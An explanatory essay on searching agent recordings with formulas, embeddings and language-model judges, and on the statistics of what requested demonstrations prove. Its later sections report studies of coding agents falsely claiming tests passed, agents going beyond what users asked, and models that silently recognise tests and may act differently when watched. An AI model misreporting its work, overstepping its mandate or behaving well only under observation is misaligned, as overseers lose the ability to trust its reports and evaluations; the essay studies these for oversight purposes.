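Translators trained on requirements may also produce the wrong kind of formula for a search. Suppose someone asks to see the agent braking after another car cuts in. As a requirement, "if a car cuts in, the agent brakes" becomes

G(cut-in → F brake)

Here → means "if ... then". The formula is true of every clip in which no car ever cuts in, because nothing in such a clip breaks the rule. If cars rarely cut in, most of the results will show ordinary driving. The person wanted

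F(cut-in ∧ F brake)

which matches only if a car does cut in and the agent brakes at that moment or later. A requirement has to rule out bad runs, whereas a search has to find occurrences.

Even people who know temporal logic well can write the wrong formula. The formula that Amitai and colleagues print for the text boxes in their pilot has the form "if the clip begins in the start state, then no forbidden action occurs until the end state". Used literally, it would match any clip that begins in another state. The formulas for their final menus use "and" instead of "if ... then".

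Reading the formula back in English might not expose this mistake, because "Whenever a car cuts in, the agent eventually brakes" sounds like what the person asked for. They would discover the problem only by watching the clips, so the system should show a few before asking for approval.

### Searching without a formula

A program can skip logic altogether and compare the request with the clips directly. One way is to use an embedding model, like the one in SySLLM, but trained to give similar lists of numbers to videos and to sentences that describe them. The program then ranks the clips by how close their lists are to the request's. The usual measure of closeness for two lists u and v is

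similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the request is (0.6, 0.8), clip A is (0.8, 0.6) and clip B is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the similarities are 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for A and 0.6 for B. The program therefore shows A first.

This method needs no predicates and accepts any words. But some clip always has the highest similarity, even if the agent has never done what the person asked about. The method is also likely to have trouble with order and negation. "The frog crosses without turning back" and "the frog crosses, then turns back" share most of their words and would probably get similar lists, although the first rules out what the second describes. A model trained on ordinary video may also interpret a green rectangle moving among blue ones poorly.

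The other way is to have a language model judge each clip. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) comes close to this with agents that play a racing game. A model receives images and driving data from two 15-second clips, each of a different agent, and describes how the agents behave in relation to a stated goal without revealing whether either achieved it. The program joins the descriptions into an account of three minutes of driving, and a language model decides which agent did better. A similar judge could read descriptions of the highway agent's clips and decide whether each clip showed a risk.

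Finding a few moments among thousands is much harder than choosing the better of two runs. Suppose 20 of 10,000 clips show a real risk, and a judge accepts 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It would return 18 correct clips and about 200 incorrect ones, so only about 8% of the results would be right, even though the judge is wrong about only 2% of all the clips. A second, more careful check of the returned clips would help, but it couldn't recover the two that the judge missed.

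A judge that works from descriptions is also limited by what they include. If they mention a lane change but not the distance to the car behind, the judge has to guess whether the change was risky. A judge could search Admoni and colleagues' captioned runs in this way, with the same limits.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) combines learned recognition with logic. People label a set of recordings with simple properties, such as whether the agent is at a red object or a triangle. The program trains a detector for each property and combines the detectors by formal rules. It can then recognise a sequence such as a visit to a red triangle, then to something green, then to something blue that isn't a triangle, even if that sequence never appeared in the labelled recordings. Li and colleagues add that vision-language models used to reward agents are known to struggle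 with long, complex tasks, or to hallucinate.

Li and colleagues use their detectors to train new behaviour, but detectors might also work for search. Several people could label a few hundred lane changes as risky or not, and a detector trained on their labels could then serve as a predicate in a formula. The detector would reflect those people's idea of risk, which the person typing the request might not share.

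### Searching the transcripts of language-model agents

Practical tools already let people search the records of agents built on language models in plain language, because those records are text. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets a person describe a behaviour in ordinary words and has a language model look for it in a collection of transcripts. Someone could ask for runs in which a coding agent reported that tests had passed when it hadn't run them. The transcript contains the evidence, which is the agent's report and the commands it ran.

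The wording of the request still matters a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents' reports, GPT-6 Astra caught far more unfaithful claims when the researchers gave it detailed instructions based on known mistakes than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. A one-line search query gives the model no such instructions. The person searching may not know which mistakes to describe until they have read some transcripts, and by then they need the search less.

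Value words such as "reckless" are no clearer in text than in video. A search for reckless actions by a coding agent might return every file deletion, including deletions of temporary files the agent created itself. But the person can read the passage and see why the model chose it. With a video, they would also have to trust that the model had interpreted the images correctly.

### A controller that answers questions

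Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that accepts free-text questions about a reinforcement-learning agent, although it answers with graphs and explanations instead of clips. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. A language model called the coordinator reads each question and sends it to one of five kinds of tool. These tools can:

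- show which measurements influenced an action most
- show what rewards the agent expected from it
- simulate a different action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts
- simulate a different style of behaviour, such as a more conservative one
- simulate a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings

Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and ran the test ten times. With GPT-4.1 and a few examples in the prompt, the coordinator chose the right kind of tool for 97.5% of the questions. Accuracy was 96.6% without the examples, and 85 to 89% with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled.

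This is good evidence that a language model can sort questions of this kind. But the people who built the tools also wrote the questions, so they knew what could be asked. The participants in ASQ-IT's pilot didn't, and their requests were much harder to use. Kim and colleagues did not run a user study.

A request for a more conservative controller shows what can happen after the question reaches the right tool. The system turns "conservative" into a number, α, and recalculates each action as

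new action = previous new action + α × (original action − previous new action)

Suppose the pump is at 2 volts and the agent would raise it to 4. With α = 0.3, the new action is 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6 volts. If the agent keeps choosing 4, the next action is 2.6 + 0.3 × (4 − 2.6) = 3.02, so the pump approaches 4 volts gradually. An α of 1 would leave the agent's actions unchanged. For "aggressive", the system uses an α above 1. With α = 1.5, the pump would jump from 2 to 5 volts, past the agent's chosen setting.

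"Conservative" therefore means that the pumps change slowly. A plant engineer might well mean that, but a worker who is worried about a flood might mean "leave more room for error". Suppose a tank is nearly full and the agent cuts the pump from 8 volts to 2. The conservative version cuts it only to 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 volts, so much more water keeps flowing into the tank, which leaves less room for error.

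Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 always extracted the right details from the questions, including suitable values of α for words like "conservative". But the system's rule counts any value between 0 and 1 as conservative, and that rule may not match what the user meant. In the paper's illustrated example, the user specifies α = 0.3 in the question, and so has already done the hardest part of the translation, which is choosing a number.

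The system has a better check for requests that state exact conditions. When a user describes a different controller, one language model writes the code, and another checks whether the simulated run does what the user asked. In one case, the checker rejected a run because pump 2 was not at 1.5 volts when the level in tank 4 was above 0.7. A clip search could use a similar check, but only for requests as exact as this one.

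TalkToAgent also gives only local explanations, about a particular moment or interval. It can simulate what would have happened if the controller had been more conservative between seconds 4,000 and 4,200, but it can't find times when the agent itself acted conservatively, which is what someone asking for a demonstration would want. Kim and colleagues leave explanations of the whole policy for future work.

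### Menus against free text

Amitai and colleagues plan to let a language model turn free text into ASQ-IT queries, but they give reasons for caution. Menus keep people within the range of questions that the system can answer, whereas free text lets them ask for anything and may give them worse results. Amitai and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when an interface makes them think before accepting its answer. Choosing a start, an end and a constraint makes a person work out what would count as an example, which may partly explain why ASQ-IT's users were so willing to revise their hypotheses.

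On the other hand, a menu can lead people to choose a term that is only close to what they meant. Someone interested in risk might settle for "behind another car" because it is on the list, and then judge the agent's risk-taking from clips of it following other cars. Menus also didn't prevent misunderstandings in ASQ-IT's user study. Free text would avoid some of these problems, and designers could use the requests that the system couldn't handle to decide which predicates to write next.

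The two could be combined, with a person typing a request and a language model filling in the menus for the person to check. For "show me the agent getting stuck behind someone in the top lane", the model might set the start to lane 1 and "behind", and require "behind" to stay constant. For "show me a risk in the top lane", it could set the lane and report that it had found no term for "risk". The person would then know which part of the request the search had left out. However, people might approve the completed menus without reading them and lose the benefit of having to think.

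An experiment could compare menus, free text, and free text that fills in menus. Researchers would already know which clips are right for behaviour they had planted in an agent. Nobody could draw up one correct list for a word like "risky", so each participant would have to label a sample of clips according to their own idea of risk. The researchers could then count how many of the clips that person labelled risky each system found, and how many others it returned. Some requests should be for behaviour that never occurs in the recordings, to test whether the system reports finding nothing.

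## What a requested demonstration proves

Even when a system interprets a request correctly and shows exactly the behaviour the person asked for, what the person can conclude about the agent depends on how the system produced the demonstration and what else it could have shown.

### Replaying, staging and instructing

Someone who wants to see the highway agent brake when another car cuts in could get a demonstration in three ways. The system could replay a recording of this happening, as ASQ-IT does. It could start the simulator with a car about to cut in and let the agent act. Or, if the agent can take instructions, the person could tell it to brake when the car cuts in.

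| Demonstration | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent has behaved this way at least once | How often it does so |
| Staged run | What the agent does in this situation | Whether the situation arises in ordinary use |
| Instructed performance | The agent is able to behave this way | Whether it would do so without the instruction |

A single staged run can mislead, because a policy gives each action a probability. If the agent brakes in 80% of such situations, it will fail to brake in about one run in five, so the system should repeat the run and report how often the agent braked. The staged situation also has to include everything the agent's decision depends on. For an agent with a memory, that includes what happened earlier as well as where the cars are now.

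The highway agent can't demonstrate a behaviour on request, since its network receives only the positions and speeds of cars. A programmer could train it further with a reward for braking, but the person would then be watching an agent with a different policy. Agents built on language models do take instructions. If a shop's refund agent writes a rude reply when someone tells it to, we learn that it can be rude, but almost nothing about how it treats customers. If it declines, it may still be able to write a rude reply.

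Some simulations look like demonstrations but fit none of these descriptions. Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent can temporarily replace a controller's actions, or replace its whole policy with newly written code, and simulate the result. The viewer then sees the consequences of actions that the agent didn't choose. In their examples, the change lasts from second 4,000 to second 4,200, and then the original policy takes over. The simulation shows the agent's own behaviour only from then on, as the agent deals with a situation that other actions created. A video of such a run should mark where the agent's own actions stop and start.

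### What has to be true before clips support a general claim

People rarely ask for clips just to learn that something happened once. After watching the agent brake several times, they are likely to conclude that it brakes when cars cut in. With replays, this conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The clips match the request.
2. The clips are a fair sample of all the matches.
3. The recordings resemble the conditions in which people will use the agent.

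A clip can fail to match what the user wanted because the system misread a word, or because the user misread a menu, as some ASQ-IT users did with "behind". People can catch this by watching each clip and counting only those that fit. But they won't notice matches that the search left out. Because ASQ-IT discards long clips, for example, a viewer may conclude that the agent always crosses from lane 1 to lane 4 quickly, even if it sometimes takes a very long time. To find out what a search misses, someone has to mark every crossing by hand in a random sample of the recordings and check how many the search returned.

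Whether the sample is fair depends on who or what selects the clips. ASQ-IT shows at most four matches at a time, chosen at random. But a company demonstrating its own product has a reason to pick the best ones, so a buyer should ask for a random draw and the total number of matches.

Even a random draw can answer the wrong question. Suppose cars cut in 40 times in the recordings, and the agent brakes 30 of those times. A search for a cut-in followed by braking has 30 matches, and the agent brakes in all of them. A search for cut-ins alone has 40 matches, from which we can work out how often the agent brakes:

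cut-ins followed by braking ÷ all cut-ins = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Someone who wants to know what the agent usually does should therefore describe the situation in the query and leave out the behaviour. Four clips may still be too few, because four cut-ins drawn at random from the 40 have about a 30% chance of all showing the agent braking. The search reads the whole recording anyway, so the system could report both totals if it has a predicate for braking.

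### Twelve clips and the word "always"

A3, a participant in Amitai and colleagues' ASQ-IT debugging study, may have drawn a conclusion from a query that could produce only one result. In the first task, the agent drove normally until a trigger occurred, then headed for lane 1, the top lane. A3 had to choose the trigger from four options. The first was being in lane 3 below another car, and A3 watched eight clips of this and saw nothing suspicious. A3 then made the request mentioned earlier, adding lane 1 as the end state. A3 hoped to see a crash, but a search for successful lane changes can't return one.

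A3 later tested the option "lane 4, below another car" and decided that this was the trigger, because the agent moved from lane 4 to lane 1 "always in 12 videos". A3 was right, and was so confident that they didn't test the last option.

Let p be the share of such situations in which the agent really does move to lane 1. If the 12 clips were a fair and independent sample, the probability that all of them show the move is p¹². This equals 0.05 when

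p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If the true rate were below 78%, a result of 12 out of 12 would occur less than 5% of the time. So A3 would have had good evidence that the agent usually moves to lane 1, but not that it always does, since the agent might still stay away from lane 1 in one case out of five.

Clips from the same run may not be independent, because the same traffic can lead the agent to do the same thing. If the 12 clips came from only four runs, and the clips within each run always agreed, A3 would in effect have four observations. The lower limit would then be 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. Taking only one clip from each run avoids this.

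More seriously, Amitai and colleagues don't say whether A3 had removed lane 1 from the end state before testing lane 4. If A3 hadn't, the query returned only clips that ended in lane 1, so the agent was bound to look as if it "always" moved there. An agent that moved to lane 1 in only 1% of cases would also have scored 12 out of 12, as long as the recordings contained 12 such moves. The eight uneventful clips from lane 3 wouldn't have been a fair comparison either, because A3 had watched them before asking for clips that end in lane 1.

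Clearing the end state would have removed the doubt. A3 could also have looked for exceptions, if the menus had offered a way to ask for clips in which the agent never reaches lane 1:

lane-4 ∧ below ∧ G ¬lane-1

The clips would need a minimum length, perhaps ten seconds, because a shorter clip could match simply by ending before the agent reached lane 1.

### Looking for clips that could prove us wrong

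People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. A search system makes this easy because it returns whatever they ask for. Amitai and colleagues report that confirmation bias needlessly raised the confidence of at least one ASQ-IT user, whose answer was only partly right.

A3 searched more carefully in the main task, where the agent tried to crash after being in lane 2 above another car. A3 suspected that the trigger was either this combination or being above another car in any lane. Clips of the combination showed the agent starting to lose control, and A3 became more confident that the combination was the trigger. But both hypotheses predicted that behaviour. A3 needed clips of other situations to tell them apart and to rule out lane 2 alone as the trigger.

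| Situation in the clip | If "above" is the trigger | If "lane 2" is the trigger | If the trigger is both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, above a car | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Another lane, above a car | Fault | No fault | No fault |
| Lane 2, not above a car | No fault | Fault | No fault |

A3 next asked for clips with the agent above another car, without specifying a lane. Most were from lane 2. Someone who believed that being above a car was enough to trigger the fault would probably have seen mostly faults and felt sure they were right. A3 instead tried other lanes, then tested whether lane 2 alone could trigger it and quickly ruled that out.

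Even clips of the right situation can mislead, because they don't show what happened before they began. If the agent had been in lane 2 above a car a few seconds earlier, the faulty policy could already have been in control when a clip from lane 3 started. The viewer would see a fault in lane 3 and wrongly reject the correct answer. Showing the preceding seconds would help, as would having people write down, before watching, what would change their minds.

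### When the search finds nothing

Suppose we ask to see the agent hit a car that cuts in, and the system finds no such clip. If a car cut in during n independent runs and the agent never hit one, the highest collision rate p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. With 60 runs, we can therefore say that the agent hits the car in less than about 3 ÷ 60 = 5% of such runs.

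The calculation is the same as for rare faults that never appear in a summariser's recordings, except that n includes only the runs in which the situation arose. If a car cut in during only ten of the 60 runs, the limit rises to 26%. If no car cut in, we have no limit, because the traffic never put the agent in that situation.

The search may also have misread the request or recognised only some of the collisions. A predicate that requires two cars to overlap on the screen, for example, could miss a light touch. If the search detects only half of all collisions, finding none in 60 relevant runs limits the true rate to about 10% instead of 5%.

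To find out why a search returned nothing, we can first search for cut-ins alone and count them, which gives us n. We can then stage a collision, perhaps by steering the agent's car ourselves, and check that the search finds it. If there were few cut-ins, we can stage more and let the agent drive. The system could help by reporting "a car cut in during 10 of 60 runs, and the agent hit none of them" instead of "no results".

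Staged runs can also fail to test the behaviour they were set up to test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had coding agents continue real recorded sessions while another language model steered each session towards a situation in which the agent might go beyond what the user had asked for. In some runs, the agent never came across the opportunity. Counting these runs as good behaviour would make the agent look more restrained than it is.

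### Whether recordings resemble future use

Even a complete count describes only the conditions in the recordings. An agent recorded in light traffic may drive differently at rush hour, and after a software update the recordings show only the old policy.

Developers can test this premise by forecasting an agent's behaviour and checking the forecast later. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this for chat models. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had a new model write a replacement, so each staged run began in a situation that had really arisen. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes how Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew the conversations at random, estimated how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour,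 and compared the estimates with the real rates after its release.

Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

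Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that responded unrealistically. Changes in what people asked for mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that without the simulation errors, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Recent conversations therefore seem to have resembled later ones fairly well, at least over a few months.

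Older conversations gave less accurate estimates. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI suggests this could be because the way people use AI has changed, or because volunteered chats don't represent more sensitive uses.

Collecting more recordings helps with rare behaviour only up to a point. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs in one of every ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To see how an agent behaves in such cases, someone has to work out what might cause the failure and set up those conditions.

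### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent can tell from a request for a demonstration that someone is watching. Suppose we ask the refund agent to show us how it handles customers without receipts, and it refuses all 20 of our pretend customers. In the shop's records, it refused 140 of 200 real customers without receipts, or 70%. At that rate, the chance of 20 refusals in the demonstration would have been 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Our pretend customers may have been easier to refuse than real ones, or the agent may have followed the rules more strictly because it recognised a demonstration. Either way, the records are a better guide to how it will treat next week's customers.

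Current models can pick up on such cues without mentioning them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. In every one, a simple detector that read the model's internal activity distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least about 94% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. An agent's silence about a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one. The detector may have responded partly to the style of the questions, so this result doesn't prove that the models understood their situation.

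*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. According to Heidari and colleagues, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, whereas Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. OpenAI reports that awareness of a test has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

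*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this problem the blind spot of any method that judges a model by its behaviour. The problem affects recordings of ordinary use least, because the agent acted before anyone asked for a demonstration and so can't have adjusted its behaviour to suit the request. It might still have suspected a test, but it will probably suspect one about as often in future use. Recordings of earlier tests don't have this advantage, so a system that replays clips should state where they came from.

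Staged runs can come close to ordinary use if they start from real situations. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of those with a regenerated reply, and almost all of those from traditional evaluations. In Lim and Neo's continued coding sessions, agents talked about being in a test no more often than in real sessions. But they may have suspected a test without saying so, and an agent may notice that it didn't write the earlier part of the session.

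Some situations are too dangerous or too rare to wait for a recording, and these are also hard to stage convincingly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a high-stakes task may itself make a model suspicious, because people probably don't yet use models for such work. This matters less if the agent will later do the same tasks in real use, where they should make it equally suspicious. If it won't, good behaviour in the staged run alone doesn't show whether the agent behaves well in such situations or only when it suspects a test.
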